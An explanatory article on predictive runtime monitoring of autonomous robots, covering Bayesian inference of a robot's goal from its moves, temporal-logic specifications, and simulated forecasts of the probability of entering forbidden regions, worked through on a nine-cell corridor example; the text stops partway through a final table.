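# Predictive monitoring of autonomous robots: inferring a robot's goal to warn that it will break its specification

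## What a predictive monitor is given and what it must warn of

In predictive monitoring, a program outside an autonomous robot follows the robot's position as it works, infers its goal, forecasts where it will go, and warns a person or a backup controller before the robot enters a place it must avoid or misses a place it has to visit. The method belongs to runtime verification, the field of computer science that checks running systems against a precise statement of what they should do. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, puts runtime verification between testing, which takes little effort but covers only scenarios chosen in advance, and formal proof, which covers every run of a mathematical model but scales badly to machines that move through the physical world. A runtime monitor is a program that observes only the system's current run and reports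 whether a stated property holds.

### Why an ordinary monitor reports too late

Suppose a robot starts in cell 4, the middle of a corridor of nine cells numbered 0 to 8. It must reach a dock in cell 0 and never enter a bay in cell 8. At each step it moves to a neighbouring cell, which adds 1 to the length of its path. If it goes to 5, then 6, then 7, it has broken no rule and could still turn round and drive to the dock, but it is one step from the bay.

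An ordinary runtime monitor gives no warning at this point. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), define three verdicts for such a monitor: "true" when the observations so far guarantee the property, "false" when they rule it out, and "?" while both outcomes remain open. For the property "the robot never enters the bay", the monitor returns "?" in cells 4, 5, 6 and 7, and "false" only in cell 8, when the robot is already in the bay.

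One simple remedy is to widen the forbidden region. If the monitor also treats cell 7 as forbidden, the alarm sounds one step earlier; if it adds cells 5, 6 and 7, the alarm sounds three steps earlier. But then it also sounds for every robot that strays one cell to the right before heading for the dock. Schirmer used a more refined method for drones, extending a geofence monitor (a geofence is a virtual boundary around permitted airspace) to compute the time left until a possible breach. An operator can then see how soon a breach could happen, but not how likely it is.

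Another remedy is to look ahead with a model of the robot. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, built a monitor that considers only the futures the model allows and returns "false" as soon as none of them satisfies the property. They tested it on a rover inspecting a simulated nuclear waste store, where the rover must drive back to the entrance and abort after a high radiation reading. After such a reading, the monitor reported that the mission could not be completed two events before the rover aborted. This verdict holds only if the rover obeys the rule. When the rover carried on despite the reading, the monitor rejected the illegal move only as it happened, so it gave no advance warning.

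*Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2026) also describes a monitor designed to raise an alarm when a violation has happened or become inevitable. In the corridor, this would give no advance warning, because the robot can turn back even in cell 7, so a violation becomes inevitable only when it occurs. If the robot were moving too fast to stop, the violation would become inevitable earlier.

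What a supervisor needs in cell 7 is a probability. Sankaranarayanan, in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, poses the problem in this form: from the past states of a vehicle, forecast its future states, and compute the probability that they meet an unsafe set. For a robot with an assigned task, the quantity of interest is the violation probability:

V(t) = Pr(the robot breaks its specification at some step from t + 1 to t + H, given its positions up to t)

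The horizon H is how many steps ahead the monitor forecasts. With H = 3 in the corridor, V is zero in cell 4 whatever the robot's goal is, because the bay is four steps away. An alarm based on that forecast therefore cannot come before the robot reaches cell 5.

A monitor can obtain such a forecast by extrapolating the robot's recent motion. This can work well enough over a few seconds, but over longer periods the robot turns corners. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2021), in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference*, argue that extrapolation will often fail unless the monitor also has some information about the task. In their worked example, a robot was travelling in a straight line, but their monitor used a list of candidate goals to predict a right turn with high probability. They call the robot's current task or subtask its "intent". The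 term refers to a goal that would make the observed route reasonably efficient, not to a mental state.

### Assigned specification, declared intent, inferred intent

The assigned specification defines which regions the robot must reach (required regions) and which it must avoid (forbidden regions). In the corridor, the specification is "reach the dock and never enter the bay".

A declared intent is a plan that the operator or the robot has announced in advance, such as a flight volume filed with an air traffic service. The corridor robot's operator might announce that the robot will drive straight to the dock through cells 3, 2 and 1.

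The inferred intent is the monitor's probability distribution over the robot's possible goals, given its movements. After the robot has gone from 4 to 5 to 6, the monitor might assign probability 0.9 to the bay and 0.1 to the dock.

The monitor infers the robot's intent, uses it to make a forecast, and compares the forecast with the assigned specification or the declared intent. These comparisons can give different results. For example, a robot that moves from 4 to 5 has already departed from its announced plan, but it has not violated its assigned specification and may never do so. In *Temporal Logic-Based Intent Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2023) say that the comparison with a stated intent serves to expose failures and deviations during deployment.

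A robot breaks its specification by where it goes, so the monitor uses the inferred goal to forecast the robot's path. Checking the goal directly against the specification would be simpler, but it would miss some violations and warn of others too early. A robot may have an acceptable goal, such as a charger, but the most efficient route to it may run through a forbidden room. Or the robot may be heading for a forbidden region well beyond the forecast horizon, which leaves an operator plenty of time to redirect it.

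Declared intents are also not fully reliable. In aviation, Kuchar and Yang (1997), in *Incorporation of uncertain intent information in conflict detection and resolution*, modelled the probability that an aircraft follows the intent information available about it, which treats an announced plan as uncertain evidence. Sometimes no plan is announced. Sankaranarayanan's motivating cases include the drone incident that shut Gatwick airport and an intrusion at an airfield in Fort Worth, and a monitor is unlikely to receive a plan from an intruder.

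### The map as a graph

The monitor needs a map on which it can count moves and add up costs. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan cut the workspace into finitely many cells and treat the result as a weighted graph with four parts:

- a set of cells C;
- a set R of allowed moves, each leading from one cell to another;
- a labelling L, which attaches names such as "dock" or "mountain" to cells;
- a cost ω for each move, such as distance or time.

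For the corridor, C is {0, 1, ..., 8}, R links each cell to its neighbours, L attaches "dock" to cell 0 and "bay" to cell 8, and every move costs 1. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its moves. From cell 4, the lowest-cost routes to the dock and to the bay both cost 4, so the starting position favours neither. From cell 5 they cost 5 and 3, and from cell 7 they cost 7 and 1. These differences are used to infer the robot's goal from its movement.

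Real maps are larger but of the same type. For their 2021 experiments, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan laid a grid of 50 by 50 cells over a room of 8.4 by 18.8 metres in which people had walked between known goals. In the 2023 version, a cell represents a set of robot states, such as positions within some region combined with speeds within some bounds. Sankaranarayanan lists simplified robot dynamics as a drawback of the 2021 method. A graph that records only positions cannot represent momentum or a turning circle.

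The 2021 framework also assumes that the monitor always has the complete map and receives any change to it immediately. The monitor does not know the robot's mission. The assumption about the map is mild in a warehouse with fixed shelves but much stronger where people move pallets and close doors, because a robot avoiding an obstacle missing from the map can appear to have a different goal.

### Writing down what the robot must and must not do

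Specifications and intents both use a small part of linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Each formula is true or false of a path, an endless sequence of cells in which each step is an allowed move. Most of what follows needs only three constructions.

"Always not", written □¬, forbids something at every moment. The formula □¬bay holds for a path that never enters cell 8.

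"Eventually", written ◇, requires something to be true now or later. The formula ◇dock holds for a path that reaches cell 0, however long it takes.

The corridor robot's assigned specification is ◇dock ∧ □¬bay, where ∧ means "and". The robot must reach the dock at some point and never enter the bay.

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's 2021 monitor allows intents of exactly this form, with any number of regions to avoid and at least one to reach, in any order. They use these formulas to describe what a robot may be trying to do, while a regulator or operator would use them to describe what it should do. The shared notation is convenient, but it is one reason the two are easy to confuse. For example, ◇bay is a valid formula for an inferred intent, but that intent clearly breaches the assignment.

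### What a finite stretch of movement can settle

Paths in the logic are infinite, but a monitor has only the part the robot has already travelled. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, work out which questions can be answered from that part. The verdict on a formula is true if every possible continuation of the finite path satisfies it, false if none does, and open otherwise. Ferrando and colleagues' monitor uses the same definition but counts only the continuations that their model allows.

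A formula is a safety formula if, whenever it is false, some finite path refutes it. The standard example is □¬bay. A formula is a guarantee formula if, whenever it is true, some finite path confirms it, as with ◇dock.

| Formula | A finite path can confirm it | A finite path can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| □¬bay (never enter the bay) | no | yes, on entering cell 8 |
| ◇dock (reach the dock at some point) | yes, on reaching cell 0 | no |
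| ◇dock ∧ □¬bay (the assigned specification) | no, since the bay stays reachable | yes, on entering cell 8 |
| □◇dock (visit the dock infinitely often) | no | no |

The "no" beside ◇dock means that a robot that has circled for an hour without docking has not violated "eventually", because it may dock in the next minute. A monitor can therefore warn that a robot will miss a required region only if the specification sets a deadline. The "no" beside the assigned specification matters less in practice, because if the mission ends at the dock, the operator counts the task as done at that point.

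The formula □◇dock, which requires the robot to visit the dock infinitely often, is a harder case. After any finite path, the robot might keep returning to the dock forever or might never return, so no finite number of visits shows whether it will satisfy the formula. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument about the common requirement that every request eventually receive an acknowledgement. Any finite record can be extended to an endless run that satisfies this requirement and to another that breaks it, so a monitor for it never reaches a verdict.

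For this reason, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan restricted the intents in their 2021 work to safety and guarantee formulas. By 2023 they had relaxed the restriction, arguing that tasks such as patrolling last long enough to treat as endless. This is consistent with the theory. A finite path cannot prove that a robot is on an endless patrol, but it can make the patrol a much better explanation than the alternatives, which is enough for a probabilistic monitor.

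### From observation to response

A complete predictive monitor works in six stages:

1. Observe: the monitor records the robot's position at each step.
2. Infer: it divides its belief among a finite list of possible intents, usually on the assumption of noisy rationality, which means that the robot mostly but not always takes the cheaper way to its goal.
3. Forecast: it turns that belief into probabilities for where the robot will be at each step up to the horizon.
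4. Compare: it computes how likely the forecast movements are to break the assigned specification or depart from the declared intent.
5. Alarm: it raises an alarm when that probability reaches a chosen threshold.
6. Respond: a person or a backup controller stops the robot, redirects it, or decides that the alarm was false.

In their 2021 experiments, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan measured how often the robot's later position was among those their monitor had forecast as possible, and how long the computation took. They set no alarm threshold and counted no false alarms, so their accuracy figures do not show how good the warnings would be.

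### Where the idea came from

This kind of monitor combines three older lines of research. The first is plan recognition, a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding the plan that best explains a series of observed actions. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, Charniak and Goldman (1991) built a network of probabilities and used it to pick out the likeliest plans. The second is air traffic research, which used intent to predict conflicts. In *Intent-Based Probabilistic Conflict Detection for the Next Generation Air Transportation System*, Hwang and Seah (2008) used a model of aircraft motion for short-term prediction and "verified or inferred intents" for the long term. In an example on the project page, *Intent-Based Probabilistic Conflict Detection*, an aircraft turns to avoid bad weather at 220 seconds and the smallest separation, about 2 nautical miles, comes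 at 505 seconds. A monitor that recognised the purpose of the turn at once would have nearly five minutes before the closest approach. The third is runtime verification, which contributed formal specifications and the practice of checking them during operation. In *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*, Havelund and Roşu (2001) presented their tool mainly for testing software but also envisaged monitoring safety-critical systems. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan combined the three lines for mobile robots in 2021, using temporal logic formulas as the candidate plans. Researchers have since used other kinds of forecasting model, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists both predictive monitors that learn their model of the future from data and those that receive one from their designers.

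## Inferring the goal from observed movement

A move is evidence about a robot's goal when it would be efficient for one goal and wasteful for another. To use that evidence, a monitor needs a list of possible goals, the effort needed to achieve each goal from every cell, and an assumption about how often robots make wasteful moves. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's 2021 algorithm combines these, and most of the computation can happen before the robot sets off.

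### Generating the list of possible goals

The algorithm starts from templates, which are temporal logic formulas with holes where the names of regions go. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan list four common ones:

- □¬? (avoid a region);
- ◇? (reach a region at some point);
- ◇(? ∧ ◇?) (reach one region and then another);
- ◇? ∧ □¬? (reach one region while avoiding another).

The monitor builds the hypothesis set by filling the holes with every combination of labels on the map, never using the same label twice in one formula. The corridor has two labels, "dock" and "bay", so each template yields two formulas and the set has eight. One of them is ◇(bay ∧ ◇dock), an errand in which the robot fetches something from the bay and takes it to the dock.

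For their experiments, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan used a different family of formulas. Every labelled region is either required or forbidden, and there is one formula for each way of sorting the regions into those two groups. In the corridor this gives four: dock only, bay only, both, and neither. (Their general definition asks for at least one required region, which would exclude "neither", but the count they give for the experiments includes it.)

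In either case, the monitor can only identify a goal that is on its list. This restriction is standard in goal recognition research. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a very different technique but still defines the problem as picking the true goal from a finite set of candidates.

### Working out what each goal costs

For the formula ◇dock, the remaining cost is the length of the shortest route to the dock. Formulas that mention several regions also require a memory of where the robot has been. If it must visit the bay and then the dock, the right move from cell 6 depends on whether it has already been to the bay.

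This memory comes from an automaton, a small machine that changes state when the robot enters a labelled cell. The errand's automaton has three states: nothing visited, bay visited, and errand complete. If a formula forbids a region, its automaton also has a reject state, which it enters when the robot enters that region and never leaves.

Translating a temporal logic formula generally produces a Büchi automaton, which runs on infinite paths. A path satisfies the formula if the automaton passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The 2021 formulas produce a simpler kind of automaton. Once the robot has visited every required region, the automaton enters an accepting state, and from there it can only stay among accepting states or move to the reject state. The monitor can therefore treat reaching an accepting state as reaching the goal.

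The next step combines the automaton with the map to form a graph called the product, in which each node is a pair of a cell and an automaton state. Each move keeps the weight it had on the map. The corridor has 9 cells and the errand's automaton has 3 states, so the product has 27 nodes. Cell 6 appears three times, once for each state. The path with the lowest total weight that finishes the errand leads right from "cell 6, nothing visited" and left from "cell 6, bay visited".

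Finding the lowest-cost way to satisfy a formula is now an ordinary shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves by working backwards from the accepting nodes. At each step, it settles the unsettled node with the lowest remaining cost. When there are several accepting nodes, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan connect them to one artificial destination by zero-cost moves. A single run then gives C(c, φ), the lowest cost of satisfying formula φ from cell c, for every cell on the map.

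For the errand, C is 12 from cell 4, because the robot needs four moves to reach the bay and eight to return to the dock. C is 11 from cell 5 and 13 from cell 3. A robot on this errand should therefore start by driving away from the dock, its final destination. A monitor that listed only final destinations as possible goals would misinterpret those first four moves.

These costs depend on the map and the formula but not on what the robot does, so the monitor can compute them in advance and look them up during operation. It has to recompute them when the map changes.

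The 2021 paper always calculates C from the automaton's initial state, as if the robot had visited nothing so far. Suppose the corridor robot has been to the bay and now drives from cell 7 to cell 6 on its way to the dock. For the errand formula, C is still 10 from cell 6, because the calculation includes another trip to the bay. The monitor therefore counts the move as evidence against the errand and in favour of a plain trip to the dock. This hardly affects a short forecast, since the robot is driving to the dock either way, but it would matter on a longer mission. In their 2023 work, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan maintain a separate probability for each automaton state, which keeps track of the robot's progress.

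### How likely the robot is to make each move

The costs show which move is best for each goal. To turn them into probabilities, the algorithm assumes noisy rationality:

P(c | x, φ) ∝ exp(−β(ω(x, c) + C(c, φ)))

Here x is the robot's current cell, c is a neighbouring cell, ω(x, c) is the cost of moving from x to c, and β is the rationality coefficient. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The monitor computes the right-hand side for every neighbouring cell, then divides each value by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

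Take the robot in cell 4 and suppose its goal is the bay. Moving right costs 1 and leaves 3 to go, a total of 4. Moving left costs 1 and leaves 5, a total of 6. With β = 1, the probability of moving right is

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.88

If the goal is the dock, the totals swap and the probability of moving right is 0.12.

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the totals. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, make the same assumption but first subtract the length of the shortest route, so the exponent contains only the extra distance a move adds. In the corridor, that is 0 for a move toward the goal and 2 for a move away from it, which gives the same probabilities.

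With β = 0 the robot moves at random, and with a large β it almost always takes the lowest-cost route. In cell 4, a robot bound for the bay moves right with probability 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 2. Because β multiplies a cost, its value depends on the unit of cost, so β = 1 for costs in metres is the same assumption as β = 0.01 for costs in centimetres.

A high β makes the monitor very sensitive to its own mistakes, even when the robot has a good route planner and rarely wastes a move. At β = 5, one step away from the bay multiplies the odds against the bay by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the robot was stepping around a pallet missing from the map, the monitor has almost ruled out the true goal. With a lower β, the monitor learns more slowly but recovers from such errors. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan choose β in advance, whereas Yin and colleagues estimate it during operation.

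No value of β helps when the robot deviates consistently, because the formula treats inefficiency as random and gives equally short routes equal probability. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who leaves home either for a grocery store to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Two routes to the store take equally long, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who knows this habit can conclude that the person is going to work. Under noisy rationality, the eastward steps are equally efficient for both goals, so they don't favor either one.

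Elhadad and colleagues replaced the cost calculation with imitation learning, training one model of behaviour per goal on recorded examples. They tested it on a small grid with two goals and a simulated mover that had habits of this kind. All three versions of their method identified the goal every time from the first 20 to 40 percent of the path. A comparison method that assumes near-optimal movement did no better than chance, scoring about 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The advantage disappeared when the movement was efficient and free of habits. With four candidate goals and 20 percent of the path visible, the comparison method scored 0.90, against 0.82 to 0.89 for the learned models.

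The learned approach also needs recordings of the robot pursuing each goal and a model for each goal, while the cost formula needs only a map. An operator may have such recordings for the company's own delivery robots but is unlikely to have them for an intruder, or for a forbidden bay that no robot has been sent to.

### Updating belief after a move

When the robot moves from x to c, the monitor multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability of that move under the hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

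new belief in φ ∝ P(c | x, φ) × old belief in φ

Suppose the hypothesis set for the corridor contains only ◇dock and ◇bay, each with belief 0.5, and the robot moves from 4 to 5. The products are 0.88 × 0.5 for the bay and 0.12 × 0.5 for the dock, so belief in the bay rises to 0.88. Each further move to the right multiplies the odds on the bay by e², about 7.4.

Every move in the corridor favours one goal over the other, but on a real map many moves are equally efficient for several goals. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan show this in an example with four labelled regions, where the robot had to avoid one and visit two others. Their monitor inferred which region the robot was avoiding from its first two positions. At step 7 it could not yet identify which of the other three the robot was heading for, but by step 12 the direction of travel made the next target clear.

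Bayes' rule by itself assumes that the robot never changes its goal. In this corridor, the belief then depends only on how far the robot is from its starting cell. Suppose the robot drives three cells toward the bay and then receives an order to go to the dock. The monitor assigns the two goals equal probability only when the robot is back at cell 4, and gives the dock the higher probability one cell further on. Such a monitor's delay in detecting a new goal grows with the time the robot has spent pursuing the old one.

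### Mixing, so that the monitor notices a new goal

To shorten this delay, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan add a step after each update. They scale the updated belief down by a factor of 1 − ε and share the remaining ε equally among all n hypotheses:

carried-over belief in φ = (1 − ε) × updated belief in φ + ε/n

The next update starts from the carried-over belief. The experiments use ε = 0.3. After the first move in the corridor, the bay's probability of 0.88 becomes 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.15 = 0.77. A second move to the right raises it to 0.96, and mixing lowers it to 0.82.

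The robot in the table drives from cell 4 to cell 7 and then turns back. Each value is the belief that the robot's goal is the bay, with β = 1.

| The robot moves to | Without mixing | With mixing: updated belief | With mixing: carried-over belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| cell 6 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| cell 7 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| back to cell 6 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
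| back to cell 5 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

With mixing, the monitor rates the dock as the more likely goal after one backward step instead of four. But a single misleading step has the same effect. If the robot backs up one cell to let a forklift pass while still heading for the bay, the monitor's belief in the bay falls from 0.97 to 0.40, and it may not raise an alarm that it was about to raise.

Mixing also lets belief in a formula recover after Bayes' rule has reduced it to zero. If a robot enters a region that a formula forbids, the cost of satisfying the formula becomes infinite and belief in it drops to zero. Bayes' rule updates belief by multiplication, so without mixing the belief would stay at zero.

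The value 0.3 is large. Mixing is equivalent to assuming that before every move, with probability ε, the robot picks a goal at random from the whole list. It sometimes picks the goal it already had, so with n hypotheses the probability of a change is ε(1 − 1/n). For ε = 0.3 and n = 32, that is 0.29 per move, so the robot keeps a goal for about three and a half moves on average. Few robots crossing a grid of 50 by 50 cells change goals that often, but the setting makes sense as a way to forget old evidence quickly. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan expect better forecasts from a method that accounts for how intents at successive moments are related.

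Allowing for goal changes seems worthwhile. Yin and colleagues model them with a table of probabilities, one for each possible switch from one goal to another, set so that a switch at any given step is unlikely. In 500 simulated trials, the average belief in the true goal was 0.17 when their method assumed a fixed goal, 0.31 when it allowed switching, and 0.34 when it also estimated β.

Such a table can also preserve prior knowledge that uniform mixing erases. Suppose the operator knows that robots rarely go to the bay and sets the initial belief in it to 0.05. The robot then drives along an approach lane where both goals lie straight ahead, so its moves are no evidence for either one. After five such moves, mixing with ε = 0.3 has still raised belief in the bay to 0.42. A monitor that uses prior knowledge should therefore mix in the prior distribution with weight ε instead of a uniform one,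 or use a table of switching probabilities as Yin and colleagues do.

### The ceiling on the carried-over belief

The updated belief in a hypothesis can never exceed 1. Putting 1 into the mixing formula gives the highest possible carried-over belief:

1 − ε + ε/n

With ε = 0.3, this limit is 0.85 for two hypotheses and about 0.71 for 32. An alarm with a threshold of 0.9 on the carried-over belief can therefore never sound, however clearly the robot is heading for the bay. In practice the limit is slightly lower. With β = 1, each move provides only limited evidence, so the carried-over belief would level off at 0.83 even if the corridor were endless.

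The same threshold works if the monitor applies it to the updated belief, before mixing. In the table, that value passes 0.9 when the robot reaches cell 6, two steps from the bay. Alternatively, reducing ε to 0.05 raises the ceiling to 0.975 for two hypotheses and 0.95 for 32, but the robot that turns back in cell 7 must then take two backward steps instead of one before the monitor favours the dock.

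With more hypotheses, it also matters which belief the threshold applies to. Suppose the four formulas "dock only", "bay only", "both" and "neither" start with equal beliefs, with β = 1 and ε = 0.3. After the robot has moved from 4 to 5 to 6, the updated beliefs are 0.48 for "bay only", 0.32 for "both", 0.18 for "neither" and 0.02 for "dock only". "Neither" keeps some belief because it names no destination, which makes every move away from the two regions equally likely under it. No single formula reaches 0.5, but the two under which the robot intends to visit the bay, "bay only" and "both", have a combined belief of 0.80.

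The sum is the better basis for a warning, and its maximum is also higher. If m of the n hypotheses require the bay, the combined carried-over belief in them can reach 1 − ε + εm/n. When the set contains every way of sorting regions into required and forbidden, exactly half of the formulas require any given region, so this maximum is 0.85 however many regions there are. Even if all the evidence points to the dock, the carried-over belief that the robot intends to visit the bay never drops below 0.15.

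A monitor that computes a violation probability applies its warning threshold to that probability, not to its belief about the robot's goal. But Yoon and Sankaranarayanan start their forecast from the carried-over belief, so the uncertainty built into that belief also affects the forecast.

### Maps with many labelled regions

There are 2^K ways to sort K regions into required and forbidden, and each gives one formula. Five regions give 32 formulas and ten give 1,024. A warehouse can easily have twenty regions worth labeling, which give 1,048,576.

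The automata also grow with the number of regions. If a formula requires the robot to visit N regions in any order, its automaton has to track which of them the robot has visited, which takes 2^N states. All 2^K formulas together need 3^K states, not counting reject states, or 243 for five regions and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The monitor then has to pair each of these states with every cell on the map.

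Short templates limit the number of formulas. Filling the four templates listed earlier with K labels produces 2K² formulas, which is 50 for five regions, slightly more than the full family, but only 800 for twenty. However, none of the four templates can describe longer tasks, such as a visit to three regions. This may be acceptable for forecasting the next few moves, because a robot on a long round of visits still drives to one region at a time.

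A prior distribution can favour plausible formulas, but it doesn't by itself reduce the monitor's work. To do that, the monitor can sample formulas based on the prior and the evidence instead of evaluating every formula on the list. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) does this for a broad family of tasks that combine constraints, subtasks and rules about their order. Its prior includes each candidate constraint or subtask with probability 0.8 and generates the order at random, for example as a single sequence or as several independent chains. The paper draws 10,000 samples without listing the full set of formulas.

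Goal inference can also work without a fixed list of candidate goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes open-ended goal inference, in which one process proposes possible goals and a Bayesian filter then weighs them. In a safety monitor, the risk is that the process never proposes a forbidden region. A designer could avoid this by always including the forbidden regions as candidates and using proposals only for harmless destinations.

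### How the method compares with its relatives

Cognitive scientists have also used the idea of inferring goals by assuming efficient behaviour to explain how people understand each other. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) proposed that an observer has a model of how goals lead to plans and runs it in reverse, from observed actions to the goal. They tested several versions of the model in two experiments, one on judgements while the action was unfolding and the other on judgements in hindsight. Baker and colleagues extended the account to mental states in general, including beliefs and desires, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's monitor performs the same inversion, but it only has to predict where a robot will go.

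Some later models in this tradition describe the agent's planning in more detail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an agent that makes partial plans and revises them as it goes. An exact calculation would require adding up the probabilities of all the plans the agent might have made, which is intractable, so the method tracks a limited number of guesses, each with a goal and a plan. Noisy rationality avoids this problem because it needs only the remaining cost from each cell, which Dijkstra's algorithm computes exactly. But it cannot represent a robot that is following a bad plan for an understandable reason, such as an outdated map.

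The closest work in robotics is *Bayesian intention inference for trajectory prediction with an unknown goal destination*, by Best and Fitch (2015). Their method estimates an agent's destination and its path among fixed obstacles, and they demonstrated it on recorded pedestrians. According to Yin and colleagues, it uses the same kind of move probabilities based on shortest paths and assumes that the goal and the rationality coefficient stay fixed. The 2021 algorithm replaces the destination with a formula, so a hypothesis can also include regions to avoid, and adds mixing to allow for changes of goal. If every hypothesis is just "reach this place", the automata add nothing and the two methods become very similar.

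Methods that learn a formula from complete demonstrations of a task solve a different problem. To find the formula that best explains the demonstrations, Shah and colleagues score each candidate by whether each demonstration satisfies it, not by how efficient the individual moves were. The score also favours stricter formulas. If a demonstration satisfies both a three-condition formula and a one-condition formula, it counts four times as strongly for the three-condition one. Without this preference, formulas that almost any behaviour satisfies would tend to be chosen. In a simulated navigation task with five places to visit, three of them in a fixed order, the method ranked the true formula among the five most probable when given ten or more demonstrations.

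This scoring would not work for a predictive monitor. A robot in cell 6 on its way to the bay has not yet satisfied ◇bay, so its path so far would count against the correct hypothesis. The method is also slow, averaging 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. But it could be useful before deployment. Shah and colleagues suggest using the learned formulas for monitoring. An operator with recordings of past missions could run the method overnight to learn the usual tasks and put them in the hypothesis set, where the 2021 algorithm would choose among them one move at a time.

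## From an inferred goal to a forecast of position

Even when the monitor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the robot heading for the bay, it still has to estimate how likely the robot is to get there within the horizon. It can reuse the noisy-rationality formula for this, because the formula gives the probability of every move under each goal, including moves the robot has not yet made.

### Simulating possible futures

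The usual method is to simulate many possible paths and count where they go. For each path, the monitor:

1. starts from the robot's current cell;
2. draws an intent at random, choosing each hypothesis with a probability equal to the current belief in it;
3. draws a move to a neighbouring cell, using the move probabilities for that intent;
4. repeats step 3 until it reaches the horizon.

If 90 of 300 simulated paths are in a cell at step 10, the forecast probability that the robot will be in that cell then is 0.3.

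Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 4, four cells from the bay, and the monitor's belief is 0.8 that its goal is the bay and 0.2 that it is the dock, with β = 1. Of 300 simulated paths, about 240 have the bay as their goal. In each of these, the robot moves right with probability 0.88 at every step, so the chance of four right moves in a row is 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60. About 144 of the 240 paths therefore reach the bay in four steps, and almost none of the other 60 do. The forecast probability that the robot reaches the bay in four steps is about 144/300, or 0.48.

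The count varies from one batch of paths to the next. With 300 paths, the standard error on 0.48 is about 0.03, which is small enough for most purposes. Rare violations are harder to estimate. If the true probability is 0.01, there is a 5% chance that none of the 300 paths enters the forbidden region. Yin and colleagues found that going from 100 to 500 paths barely changed forecast accuracy on a grid of 101 by 81 cells. However, they were scoring the robot's most likely position, which takes far fewer paths to find than a small risk does.

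Yin and colleagues chose sampling because the number of possible sequences of goals and moves grows so quickly that they considered an exact calculation intractable. On a grid, however, the next move depends only on the current cell and the current goal, so the monitor can merge all paths that share both and keep one probability for each pair. With 32 hypotheses and 2,500 cells, that is 80,000 numbers to update per simulated step. Sampling is still simpler to program and easier to extend to a robot with momentum.

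### Being in the bay and having entered it

The forecast above gives the robot's position at one future step, while the violation probability is the chance that the robot enters the forbidden region at any step up to the horizon.

In the corridor, these two probabilities differ widely. Every move changes the cell number by one, so a robot that starts in cell 4 is in an odd-numbered cell after five moves, and the probability that it is in the bay, cell 8, at step 5 is zero. But the probability that it has entered the bay by then is 0.48, because it may have reached the bay at step 4 and backed out, which already breaks its specification. Few real maps have this odd-even pattern, but a drone that crosses a narrow strip of closed airspace creates the same problem. It may be inside the strip for only one or two steps, and a forecast of its position at any other step will miss the violation.

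Combining the forecasts for separate steps does not solve this. Suppose the robot has a 0.3 probability of being in a forbidden region at step 6 and a 0.3 probability at step 10. If the same simulated paths are inside the region at both steps, the chance of being inside at either step is 0.3. If no path is inside at both steps, the chance is 0.6. The forecasts for the separate steps are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which probability is correct.

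The monitor therefore has to keep each whole path, mark it when it first enters the region, and count the marked paths at the end. This adds almost no computation, and the times of first entry also show how long a supervisor would have to react. The simulation in the 2021 method already produces whole paths, so it could supply this count, but Yoon and Sankaranarayanan used it only to forecast positions at a chosen future step.

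### Whether a simulated robot keeps its goal

The procedure above draws one intent for each simulated robot and keeps it, whereas the 2021 method draws a new intent before every simulated move. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge that redrawing implicitly assumes the robot's intents change arbitrarily from step to step.

For the robot in cell 4, a fresh draw makes the probability of each move to the right

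0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73

and the probability of four in a row 0.73⁴ ≈ 0.28. With a fixed intent it was 0.48. Redrawing lowers the estimate because a path to the bay now needs four favourable draws of the intent instead of one. The same is true of any straight run into a forbidden region: the average of the fourth powers of some probabilities is never smaller than the fourth power of their average.

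The actual 2021 procedure lowers the estimate further because it also repeats the mixing step before every simulated move. With ε = 0.3 and two hypotheses, the belief that the bay is the goal falls from 0.8 to 0.71, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.57 over the four moves, and the chance of going straight into the bay drops to 0.13. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, a monitor with fixed intents would sound the alarm, but the 2021 procedure would not.

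Repeated mixing also limits the inferred goal's influence on a long forecast. At the tenth simulated move, the belief the monitor inferred from the robot's behaviour has a weight of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and a uniform distribution over the whole list of intents has the other 97%.

Over longer horizons, the error from redrawing changes direction. The table gives the probability that the robot has entered the bay, again for a start in cell 4 with belief 0.8 and β = 1. The calculation leaves out the repeated mixing and assumes that a robot stays at the dock once it reaches it.

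| Horizon | Intent fixed for each path | Intent redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.48 | 0.28 |
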